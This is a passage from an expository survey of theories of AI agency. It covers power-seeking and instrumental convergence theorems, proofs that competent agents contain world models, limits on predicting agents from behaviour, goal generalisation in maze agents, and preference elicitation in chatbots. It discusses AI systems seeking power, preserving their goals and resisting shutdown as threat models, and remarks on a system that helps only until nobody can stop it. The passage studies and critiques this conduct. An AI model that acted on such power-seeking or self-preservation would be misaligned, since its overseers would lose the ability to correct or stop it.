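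Their other objections concern what the numbers can express. A reward function that depends only on the present state cannot reward someone for keeping a promise unless that state includes a record of the promise. A single number also hides conflicts between a person's values. For example, someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a richer country with no political freedom may be unable to rank them.

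A defender could answer each objection by letting utilities depend on more of the history or on finer distinctions between outcomes. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that we could then no longer tell a reasonable utility function from one that just repeats the behaviour. Utility functions are useful in practice because engineers keep them compact, and a compact function will wrongly predict what some people do in some situations.

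Some researchers consider analyses based on expected utility only weakly informative about AI systems, and suggest looking at the mechanism inside the system and the economic or evolutionary pressures on it. That seems right when the utility function could be anything. It is less convincing once a developer has measured a system's choices over fixed outcomes and found that they fit expected utility theory.

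### The prediction that agents seek power

The theory's boldest prediction is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with different goals will tend to seek some of the same means to achieve them. This is supposed to hold even if we don't know an agent's utility function. Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued for it, counted survival, resources and keeping one's present goals among these means.

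In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this claim by studying the optimal policies for many possible reward functions. In one central case, they drew each state's reward independently from the same distribution and let the agent care almost as much about the distant future as about the present. Optimal policies then tend to steer towards parts of the environment from which the agent can reach more final states.

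Suppose a robot starts at a fork. The left path leads to one room, where it must stay for good. The right path leads to a hall with three more rooms, and it can settle in any one of them. We draw a reward between 0 and 1 at random for each of the four rooms, and the hall has none. The best room is equally likely to be any of the four, so a perfectly patient robot goes right three times out of four. If the robot multiplies the value of a reward by $\gamma$ for each step of delay, it goes right only when $\gamma$ times the best reward on the right exceeds the reward on the left. The best of the three averages 3/4, which gives

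$$P(\text{right})=\tfrac{3}{4}\gamma.$$

This is about 74% for $\gamma=0.99$ but only 37.5% for $\gamma=0.5$, so an impatient robot usually goes left.

The result also depends on how we divide the building into states. If we split the left-hand room into ten corners, each with its own random reward, and the robot can settle in any of them, ten of the thirteen final states are on the left. A patient robot then goes left about 77% of the time, although the building is the same. If rewards may depend on the whole history of actions, the tendency disappears. A robot that presses one of two buttons ten times has 1,024 possible sequences, and half of them begin with each button. If each sequence has a random utility, the robot is equally likely to start with either button, even if one of them would give it control of the building.

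In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test Bostrom's claim. He grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent will have desires and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires, though he thinks it reasonable to doubt both. For instance, an agent trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. He then asks whether the agent's chance of choosing a particular act from $n$ options is greater than $1/n$.

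Gallow's first objection is that having something and pursuing it are different. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay itself by stopping to gather resources. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* makes the same distinction. Some people reply that acquiring power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. His answer works for drawbacks such as risk or boredom, but less well for time and effort, which greater ability can reduce whatever the agent wants.

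Gallow does find three biases. One is a small bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can choose one outcome for certain, a second for certain, or a coin toss between two others, and its desires for the four outcomes are independent draws from the same bell curve. The value of the coin toss is the average of two draws, so it is less often extreme, and the coin toss is the best option about 30% of the time, rather than the 33% it would be if all three options were equally likely to be best.

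Another bias is towards keeping present desires. If the agent's desires change at random, its later self will choose things that its present self may not want. One exception is an agent that wants a button pressed and can get it pressed more often by giving its later self a stronger desire to press it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all.

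The last bias is towards acts that leave more choices open, as in the fork example. Gallow denies that this amounts to seeking power in the ordinary sense. An agent that spends most of its money to enter a shop with a longer catalogue may have more choices but fewer resources. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the three biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. But he has to specify the decision before he can calculate anything, and he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions a superintelligence would face. If most of those decisions resembled the fork, with resources down the right-hand path, the bias towards more choices would often also be a bias towards resources.

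Even an agent that wants power may not want it enough to destroy everyone else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such agents to states, which seek power but may still give some weight to the welfare of people in other states.

Some critics offer chess programs as a counterexample to instrumental convergence. These programs became far stronger than any human without trying to shut down other software to free up memory, which could have improved their play. The usual answer is that a chess program chooses only among legal moves and evaluates only board positions, so shutting down other software is not one of its options. This is a good answer, but it means we cannot apply the prediction to a new system until we know which actions it considers and which outcomes it can tell apart.

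## What does behaviour reveal about beliefs and goals?

We usually can't inspect a trained network to find out what it expects its actions to do, but we can watch how well it acts. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved three theorems about how much an observer can learn this way. Two of them show that a system that performs well enough must contain information about how its environment works. But the other shows that an observer who knows a system's goal and its past choices may still be unable to rule out any choice in a new environment.

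### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked whether an agent can cope with new conditions without learning what causes what. In their setting, a situation consists of variables linked by cause and effect. An agent sees part of the situation and makes one decision, and its utility depends on the situation and the decision. Someone then intervenes, for example by fixing the value of one variable or adding noise to it. The agent knows what has changed but has no chance to practise under the new conditions.

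The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the situation, just as a doctor's diagnosis doesn't change which disease the patient has. It also assumes that no single policy is best in every environment. Its most demanding assumption is that the agent does well after every intervention that changes a variable without regard to the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions.

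If an agent always makes the best decision, an observer who knows its utility function can use its decisions to work out the causal relationships, and their probabilities, among all the variables that affect its utility. Real agents fall short of the best expected utility by some amount, called the regret. When the regret is small, the errors in the observer's model are at most proportional to it, although the model may omit weak causal links.

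The proof works by finding the point at which the best decision switches. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for saying correctly whether a patient has a certain disease, and 80% of the patients on a ward have it. The agent should at first answer "ill". We then tell it that a treatment has removed the disease from a randomly chosen share of the ward. If the share is 30%, 56% of the patients are still ill and the answer should stay the same. If it is 40%, only 48% are ill and the agent should answer "healthy". The switch comes at 37.5%, where the chance of illness is one half. An observer who sees the agent switch there can calculate the original rate by dividing 0.5 by the untreated share, 0.625, which gives 80%.

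She can then repeat the test after telling the agent that a drug has lowered every patient's blood pressure. If the agent now switches at about 17%, the disease rate at the lower blood pressure is 60%, so high blood pressure must be one of the causes. Regret makes these estimates less precise. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between about 34% and 41% in the original test, so she could conclude only that the original rate was between 76% and 84%.

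The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as an environment where a variable changes the spread of outcomes but not their average, and so never affects the best decision. Richens and Everitt expect that they could also drop the restriction to decisions that leave the situation unchanged, since it mainly simplifies the proof.

The theorem concerns the information in the agent's policy and doesn't show how the agent stores or uses it. A lookup table with the right decision for every possible intervention would satisfy the theorem, just as a system that reasons about causes would. Richens and Everitt also prove that a correct causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility function over the same variables, so an agent that copes with every intervention while pursuing one goal has the information it would need to pursue a different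 goal in the same environment.

### Agents that reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that agents that reach a wide enough range of goals must have internal representations of the world. For those agents, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations of it.

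The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The probabilities of moving between states don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, which is either a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The agent's policy is deterministic. On every goal with up to $n$ steps, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

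Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For example, suppose $P$ is 0.7 and the failure rate is 10%. The estimate is within about 10 percentage points of the truth if the agent can manage goals with up to 50 steps, and within about 5 if it can manage 200. Even an agent with a failure rate of 90% must contain enough information for an estimate within 10 points if it can manage goals with about 420 steps.

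To get the estimate, the observer gives the agent a series of either-or goals. For example, a robot might face a door that closes by itself and opens on 70% of pushes. The robot must press one of two buttons and then push the door ten times. If it presses the left button, it succeeds when at most $r$ of the pushes open the door. If it presses the right button, it succeeds when more than $r$ do. With $r=6$, the right button gives a 65% chance of success. With $r=7$, the left button is better, with a 62% chance. A robot that always chooses the better button therefore switches from right to left at $r=7$. From this switch alone, without seeing the robot touch the door, the observer can infer that the door opens on between 65% and 74% of pushes. With 100 pushes instead of ten, she could narrow this to about one percentage point.

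### Which agents escape?

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only cares about the next step, its behaviour reveals nothing about the size of the probabilities, even if it chooses the best possible actions. To open the door on the next push, the robot needs to know that pushing works better than its other actions, but not whether it works 70% or 7% of the time.

Other agents contain a model with gaps. If an agent has a 10% failure rate on 50-step goals, its estimate for an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 may be off by almost 0.7 percentage points, nearly seven times the probability itself. The agent could be highly capable and still treat a rare accident as impossible. The theorem also assumes that the agent can always return to an earlier state, so it doesn't cover a robot that can fall down the stairs and break, or a system whose operators can shut it down permanently.

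*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes some of the original restrictions and extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The door example shows why a limit is needed. A robot that tosses a coin to choose its button and does everything else correctly always has at least half the best possible chance of success, but we can learn nothing about the door from its choice of button.

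*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over the test goals, which is easier to check than good performance on every goal. Its results also cover agents that see only part of their environment. Such an agent's memory must distinguish past experiences that call for different predictions in the tests. But an observer can't always recover the hidden process behind those experiences, because different processes can produce the same observations. Nayebi also stresses that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

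Even with full observation, we can't infer from an agent's choices what it believes would have happened if it had chosen differently. Suppose half of all patients would recover if given a drug, and half would recover without it. The same people may recover either way, or the drug may cure one half and harm the other. An agent can choose perfectly without knowing which of these is true, so its choices don't reveal which one it believes.

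### Predicting a new choice from old ones

Both theorems so far assume the observer can test the agent under a great many interventions or goals, but she usually has records from one environment and wants to predict what the agent will do in another.

Suppose doctors at a hospital choose between treatments A and B. An agent picks one of the treatments and earns a point if the next patient to receive it recovers. Patients recover 68% of the time after A and 42% after B, so the agent always picks A. It may believe that A is the better cure and has the same effect on everyone, or it may believe that doctors give A mostly to patients with milder disease. For example, suppose half of all patients have a mild form of the disease and half a severe form, and doctors give A to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones. If mild cases recover 80% of the time with A and 90% with B, and severe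 cases 20% with A and 30% with B, the overall rates are again 68% and 42%.

The hospital then starts assigning treatments by lottery. An agent with the first belief still expects 68% of patients to recover after A and 42% after B, so it keeps picking A. An agent with the second belief expects 50% to recover after A and 60% after B, so it switches to B. An observer could not have told the two agents apart from their earlier choices.

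An agent that assigned the treatments itself could discover which belief was true by trying both treatments on similar patients. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the agent is already "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its own decisions are correct in the training environment. They also assume that it maximises expected utility according to some causal model, and that the observer can see the utility and the outcomes of every decision. Even with these assumptions in her favour, the observer may be unable to predict the agent.

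Bellot and colleagues give an example in which a medical AI chooses between two treatments, C and D, and knows exactly how well each works on its training patients. The AI then moves to new patients who also take a pill that fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the training patients had. They construct two causal models that fit the training data perfectly but make different predictions about the new patients.

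| Share of patients who recover | Treatment C | Treatment D |
|---|---|---|
| In training, all patients | 60% | 40% |
| In training, patients with this blood pressure | 100% | 50% |
| With the pill, according to one model | 80% | 20% |
| With the pill, according to the other model | 40% | 80% |
| With the pill, range over all models that fit | 40–100% | 20–80% |

The last row follows from arithmetic. The patients who already had this blood pressure are 40% of the total, and C cured all of them while D cured half. The other 60% never had this blood pressure in training, so the data don't show how they would respond, and anywhere from none to all of them may recover. The total recovery rate among the new patients is therefore between 40% and 100% with C and between 20% and 80% with D. These ranges overlap, so the AI might choose either treatment.

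In this simple case, where the treatments don't affect blood pressure and the AI sees nothing else about the patient, the theorem reduces to a short rule. Let $p$ be the share of training patients who had the new blood pressure, and let $r_C$ and $r_D$ be the shares of all patients who had it and recovered with each treatment. The observer can be certain that the AI will choose C if and only if

$$r_C - r_D > 1-p.$$

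Here the left-hand side is 0.2 and the right-hand side is 0.6. If the recovery rates at this blood pressure stayed at 100% and 50%, $p$ would have to be more than two thirds for the inequality to hold. Whenever the inequality fails, the proof constructs a model that fits the data and makes D at least as good. Since $r_C - r_D$ can't be larger than $p$, a guaranteed prediction requires that more than half of the training patients had the new blood pressure. C must also have done sufficiently better than D among those patients.

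Records from several environments with different interventions give narrower ranges. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much of the AI's past behaviour she has seen.

### What the observer has to assume

All three theorems require someone to specify the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues describe the environment, the goal and the policy as three quantities, any two of which can help us find the third. Behaviour supplies only the policy. Planning uses the environment and the goal to find a policy. Methods that infer rewards from behaviour use the policy and the environment to find a goal, with the ambiguities that the tea-drinker illustrated. The theorem by Richens and colleagues uses the policy and the goal to find the environment.

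Suppose the medical AI pursues its own measure of health instead of the one its developers record. If the two measures agree at least 90% of the time when the recorded one shows recovery, the observer can still calculate limits on what the AI might prefer, although they are wider. If she knows nothing about how the measures are related, she cannot calculate any limits. The same problem arose in CoinRun, where the reward for the coin was visible but the network learned something else.

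The theorem about general agents avoids part of this problem because it assumes only that the agent succeeds at the goals it is given. For the same reason, we can't use it to distinguish a system that wants to help from one that helps only until nobody can stop it.

The theorem also changes the dispute between the two standards. Active inference and several other theories assume that every agent has a model of its world, which a critic could reject as an unjustified commitment. Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent is competent, which they consider easier to defend because evaluators can measure competence. If an agent reached many long goals but the model recovered from its choices was badly wrong, one of the theorem's other assumptions would have to be false for that agent.

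Those other assumptions are commitments too, because somebody has to divide the world into states and actions, decide where the agent ends, and treat the environment's probabilities as fixed. The theorem also concerns the environment's true probabilities rather than the agent's beliefs, which can be false. Richens and colleagues show that their method would recover an agent's own beliefs if the agent acted almost optimally according to its own model. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, which is what the critic doubted.

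Good performance on many goals also doesn't imply good performance in changed conditions. Suppose a warehouse lamp is on whenever a certain door is open. A robot can learn to predict the lamp and the door together, and reach every goal in the warehouse, without learning which one controls the other. If a technician disconnects the lamp, the robot needs that knowledge to predict whether the door will still open. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one. Evaluators should therefore not assume that a system that succeeds at thousands of tasks in one environment will understand another.

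Behaviour cannot settle some questions about an AI's beliefs. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI intends to be fair, meaning that it expects a decision to turn out as well for a person as it would if that person belonged to a different social group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with either perfect fairness or large unfairness. Someone who holds that beliefs are only patterns in behaviour could reply that there is then no fact about what the AI intends, but this is harder to accept when two candidate models predict different choices for next month's patients.

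To get past these limits, the observer has to add an assumption or look inside the system. For instance, if she assumed that the medical AI expects patients whose blood pressure comes from the pill to respond like patients who had it naturally, she could predict that it will choose C, with expected recovery rates of 100% and 50%. This assumption about the AI's model may be reasonable, but she can't check it against the training data because every model in the table's last row fits those data equally well.

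### Tests on trained systems

Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random actions, and longer records made them competent at longer goals. However much training they had, they failed completely at some goals, so they never met the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the length $n$ of the goals the agents could manage increased. This suggests that the result is more robust than its assumptions imply, at least in an environment small enough for researchers to know every probability in advance.

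For the theorem about adaptation, Richens and Everitt used simulated decisions in 1,000 random environments to measure how regret affects the recovered causal model. Each environment had only two hidden variables, each with two possible values.

Richens and Everitt's evidence from a trained network comes from a 2022 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues. They studied a GPT model, the same type of network as many language models, that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board in its internal activity. When they edited this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even for positions that could not have occurred in training. Richens and Everitt regard this as much like the behaviour of a system with a causal model.

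The Othello result fits the theorem but doesn't test it directly, because the researchers started from the network's internal activity, whereas the theorem starts from a system's decisions. Richens and colleagues add that this kind of evidence risks circularity, since it assumes that a system with a world model will respond consistently when someone edits the model. But the edits could have produced nonsense, so their success is still some evidence that the network has a world model. The edits also let the researchers test how the network would respond to boards it had never encountered, which records of its past moves might not show.

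## How well do theories of agency predict small trained agents?

The theorems about behaviour assume that someone has already tested the agent. It is harder to predict what an agent will do from a description of its training, before anyone has seen it act. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran the clearest test of such predictions so far, using agents small enough to train by the hundred.

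### Mazes with two objects

Each agent was a neural network with 4.8 million parameters that took the pixels of an 8×8 maze as input and could move up, down, left or right. In the simplest version, the maze contained one object, the goal, which was a cross, diamond, plus or ring colored black, red or blue. Reaching the goal gave the agent 1 point and ended the episode, and each step before that subtracted 0.1 points. A stage of training lasted 3 million steps, with a new maze for each episode.

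Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red or black goals. This produced 96 two-stage agents, so their first analysis covered 108 agents. They trained another 190 in mazes that contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward, for a total of 298.

In the tests, each maze contained two objects. Some were green or had one of two new shapes, neither of which had been a goal in training. The 24 objects formed 276 possible pairs. For each pair, Brown and Young ran every agent through 100 episodes and counted how often it reached each object first, and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

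### Are the agents' choices coherent?

Training on red crosses doesn't determine what an agent should do when it meets a blue cross and a red ring. It might choose by colour in some pairs and by shape in others, and end up with circular preferences. Brown and Young tested a stricter condition than the absence of circular preferences. They gave each object a score $V$ and, as in the mouse and cheese example, modelled an agent's chance of choosing an object from a pair as proportional to $e^{V}$.

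Suppose an agent chooses a red cross over a blue cross 73% of the time, and the blue cross over a red ring 73% of the time. The red cross then scores 1 more than the blue cross and 2 more than the red ring, so the agent should choose it over the red ring 88% of the time.

For each agent, Brown and Young fitted the 24 scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest, repeating this until they had held out every pair once. The object with the higher score was the agent's favourite in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, averaged over all 298 agents, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. This result excludes near-ties, in which the agent's preference was under 10 percentage points.

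This is good evidence that the choices have a simple structure, but it doesn't show that the agents value anything. If a network just heads for whatever looks most like its old goal, each object's resemblance to that goal will work as its score. Dennett would see no conflict between this description and one in terms of values, since both predict the same choices.

The preferences also depended on more than the last goal. Shape usually mattered more than colour, as other researchers had found for this type of network. Crosses had the strongest influence and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. When an agent was trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, the second stage mainly strengthened its preference for red. This agent valued crosses much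 less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

### Simulating what an agent comes to value

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences is called latent policy gradients. It represents what an agent values by a list of ten numbers, $w$, as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests. A table $S$, which is the same for every agent, converts these numbers into a value for each colour and shape. An object's value $v$ is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability of reaching $a$ is

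$$P(a)=\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1},$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The method then simulates training on these ten numbers alone. All ten start at the same value. At each of 100 steps, the simulation changes them in the direction that most increases

$$J=p+\tau\,h(p),$$

where $p$ is the probability of reaching the goal and $h(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Because of the second term, the simulated agent never becomes perfectly reliable. Without a distractor, the changes stop when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. The fitted $\tau$ was 0.698, so the goal's value should level off at about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching it 81% of the time. The second stage starts from the numbers that the first stage produced.

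Finally, Brown and Young compare the predictions with the choices of real agents and adjust $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value to reduce the errors. Together these contain 57 adjustable quantities, which are the same for all the agents. After fitting them, Brown and Young can predict a new agent's choices from its list of goals and distractors.

A simplified case shows how an early goal can persist. Suppose that training stops when the goal is worth 1.5, that shapes gain value twice as fast as colours, and that all values start at zero. Training on a red diamond makes diamonds worth 1 and red worth 0.5. If the next goal is a red cross, it is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so further training adds only 1. Crosses gain 0.67 and red gains another 0.33.

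| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Given a blue diamond and a blue cross, the agent in the second row should reach the diamond first 48% of the time and the cross first 34% of the time, even though it was most recently trained on a cross. Reversing the order of training reverses this preference.

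Psychologists have found this effect in animals. A rat that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone later played with the light, because the light already predicts the food. Brown and Young note that their method closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which accounts for such results.

### How accurate were the predictions?

The table gives the average error for several versions of the method, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

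| Version | Held-out training pipelines | Two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents | Agents with distractors, after fitting to agents without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Values each colour and shape separately | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Gives all three outcomes equal chances | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

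The middle column is the most interesting. For an agent trained in one stage, the full method makes the same predictions as the versions that ignore the order of the stages or use only the last one, so fitting them to one-stage agents can't favour one over another. Their predictions differ for two-stage agents, and there the full method did best. By Lakatos's test, this counts in the method's favour.

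Order made little difference in the other two columns. Brown and Young conclude that order has real effects but accounts for a small part of the variation, and that their method may not fully capture those effects.

The method identified the favoured object in 87.71% of pairs when fitted to all the agents. This figure isn't a forecast, because the fit included the agents it was tested on, but the error on held-out pipelines was hardly larger. Accuracy fell to 79.03% when "neither" outcomes were excluded, leaving only the choice between the two objects. The lower figure seems fairer to compare with the 89.73% from the coherence test, which also covered only that choice. By that comparison, knowing an agent's past choices is considerably more useful for prediction than knowing its training.

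Brown and Young also calculated how well any method of this form could do. With a separate score for every object and every agent, 7,152 numbers in all, the error on the full set of agents was 0.092, compared with 0.151 for their method and 0.368 for equal chances. Their method, which uses 57 numbers, therefore achieves about 79% of the possible improvement over equal chances. Some of the remaining error comes from assuming that an object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's, which is a negligibility assumption in Musgrave's terms. Under this assumption, the error was 0.125 rather than 0.092, even with separate colour and shape values for every agent.

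### Shard theory's recorded predictions

In 2023, a team of shard theorists led by Alex Turner recorded predictions about a network before examining it, and published a questionnaire so that other people could record theirs. The network, which came from the same study as the CoinRun agent, controlled a mouse in a maze and earned 10 points when the mouse reached a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right. The team wanted to know what the mouse would do when the cheese was elsewhere.

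Shard theory implies that the network should have several goals that depend on context. Respondents to the questionnaire estimated the probability of this, of a single goal that the network planned towards, and of something stranger. Four respondents gave the single goal 10% or less, but three of those four thought something stranger was more likely than several goals.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the network pursues multiple goals depending on context. This agrees with shard theory, and the forecasters were right to doubt that it had a single goal. The theory's success is hard to score, though, because the team that proposed it also judged the outcome. One question asked whether the team would conclude that the network combined a cheese-seeking policy with a corner-seeking one. Four forecasters gave this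 between 60% and 70%, and another answered "conclude what you want". The team itself had expected those two goals and at first dismissed mazes in which the mouse stopped well short of the corner as exceptions, but later decided that the network had more than two goals.

Turner predicted in advance that the straight-line distance to the cheese would affect the mouse's choice at a fork, even after allowing for the length of the path. A simple reward-maximiser's choice would depend only on path length, which determines how long the reward is delayed. The first analysis supported Turner's prediction. The follow-up found only weak evidence for it, and in a fresh batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance didn't make predictions of the mouse's choice worse.

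The evidence was stronger for two other influences. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the path to it was short and when the cheese was near the top-right corner. One forecaster had given the second influence a 90% probability. Using four distances like these, the team correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 69.1% for always predicting that it would. But the team had chosen the distances after watching this network, so this was a weaker test than predicting the behavior of an agent that nobody has observed.

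### Predictions about the network's interior

The team also made guesses about the network's internal activity, one of which failed. It measured how the activity changed when the cheese was present, then subtracted this difference while the mouse was moving. At forks, the median probability of taking the path to the cheese fell from 81% to 3%. The team thought the subtraction might have removed a general motivation to seek cheese, in which case adding the difference should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly, but adding it had very little effect. Peli Grietzer then suggested that the subtraction hid the cheese at one location. If so, a difference calculated in one maze should work in another with the cheese in the same position, and it did.

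Mini and colleagues found eleven channels (grids of numbers inside the network) that track where the cheese is, and changing them gave partial control over the mouse. On the questionnaire, four forecasters had given probabilities between 10% and 35% that the team could easily steer the mouse to a range of places, in at least 75% of mazes, by editing no more than 0.01% of the network's activity. Changing just one of 32,768 numbers often worked, but reliably only for places towards the top right. The team had not measured how often this worked overall when it announced the result, so it is unclear whether the forecasters were wrong. Turner had a hunch that this edit would move the mouse, but forgot to write the prediction down before trying the edit.

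None of this tested shard theory against a rival theory that had also made predictions in advance. One forecaster, who had talked to the team a little, expected the mouse to go to the top right and turn aside for nearby cheese. He reasoned, without relying on shard theory, that this type of network can easily learn to recognise an object wherever it appears.

A critic argued that the mixed behaviour came from narrow training and that "it seeks the cheese" would become the better description as training improved. He predicted that a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 area would find it over 95% of the time. Turner praised the prediction but said that even this network sometimes went elsewhere. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a later study of the original network, looked for goals that switch on in particular contexts and describes its findings as starting points rather than conclusive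 evidence.

### What the studies had to assume

Brown and Young chose to define the agents' preferences over objects, described by colour and shape, and counted an agent as preferring whichever object it reached first. Because they placed the objects at random and averaged over 100 episodes, an agent that always went to the nearer object would look almost indifferent between any two, and a tendency to value cheese more near one corner would hardly show up. The maze team found such effects because it looked at where things were in each maze. The high coherence score and the evidence for context-dependent goals are compatible, since the two studies measured different things.

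Both studies left open whether the network is an agent. Brown and Young don't claim that their ten numbers exist anywhere among the network's 4.8 million parameters. Shard theorists expect goals to correspond to parts of the network, so they looked for those parts. Their theory assumes more, but it can also be shown to be wrong in more ways.

The results don't rule out utility functions either. Brown and Young's scores are close to a utility function with some randomness added. The shard theorists thought no reasonable utility function could describe the mouse perfectly, but they accepted that a simple and clever one might predict it well. For example, it could make cheese worth more near the top-right corner. The effect of straight-line distance would count against the simplest functions of this kind, but they had weaker evidence for that effect than for the others.

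### From mazes to language models

Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of task, with at most two stages of training. They trained only one agent for each pipeline, so they couldn't measure how much two agents with the same training would differ by chance. They also note that much longer training might weaken the influence of early goals and of conspicuous features like the cross.

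The experiment is the first part of a research agenda that the two researchers call developmental cognitive interpretability. They want to explain a system's behaviour through variables such as goals and beliefs, and to predict how training changes those variables. They assume that behaviour out of distribution has some structure that a few understandable variables can capture. They also assume that researchers can predict those variables from the training alone, and that what they learn from some systems will carry over to similar ones trained differently. Eventually, they hope to make informal theories, including shard theory, precise enough to test in this way.

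Their main doubt is whether any of this will work for language models. They see some evidence that language models have preferences with a simple structure, but nobody has directly shown that these preferences can be predicted from training. They are starting with models trained to have particular character traits, and having those models choose between pairs of values.

The maze experiments had two advantages that will be hard to reproduce. Brown and Young could list every colour and shape in advance, but nobody has a comparable list of the features a language model might come to value. They could also train 298 agents and use them to fit 57 numbers. A developer can't train hundreds of versions of its largest model, so it would have to fit the method to small models and assume that large ones learn the same way.

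## How well do theories of agency predict large language models?

Researchers can ask a language model what it prefers, which they couldn't do with the maze agents. This makes data easy to collect, and several groups have used these answers to test whether theories of agency fit chatbots. But a model's answers may be a poor guide to what it does when it has a task to finish.

### Utility functions for chatbots

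For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, including the gift of a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed a model two events at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, and in most experiments they asked each question ten times. They tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

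They then gave each event an average utility and a variance, which allows for inconsistent answers. Let $d$ be the first event's average utility minus the second's, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be their variances. The model should then choose the first event with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}\right).$$

The function $\Phi$ turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. Suppose all variances are 0.5, and a model chooses the kayak over $10 and $10 over an hour of essay-writing, each 84% of the time. The kayak's utility must then be 2 units above the essay's, so the model should choose the kayak over the essay 98% of the time. The 500 events form 124,750 pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utilities to choices between some pairs and predicted choices between others.

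The predictions became more accurate as models became more capable. Circular preferences became rarer, appearing in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random within each pair. The larger models came closer to valuing gambles as expected utility theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

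This is a real test of expected utility theory because the researchers fixed the outcomes in advance and the models' choices could have failed to fit the theory. It is a weaker test of completeness because a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot report that it has no preference, so a preferential gap of the kind Thornley describes would be hard to see. Mazeika and colleagues treat the firmer answers of larger models as a sign of growing completeness, but they did not check for gaps by adding a small bonus to one option and seeing whether the choice changed.

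Their most striking result is that GPT-4o would apparently trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated such exchange rates between countries by fitting the curve $U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$ to the utility of saving $N$ people from country $X$.

A logarithmic curve can turn a slight preference into a large exchange rate. Suppose $a$ is 0.1 for both countries and one Japanese life scores 0.23 more than one American life. With the variances used above, the model would choose the Japanese life only 59% of the time. But it would take $e^{0.23/0.1}$, or about ten, American lives to make up the difference. A 10-to-1 rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has a strong preference.

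### Changing the question

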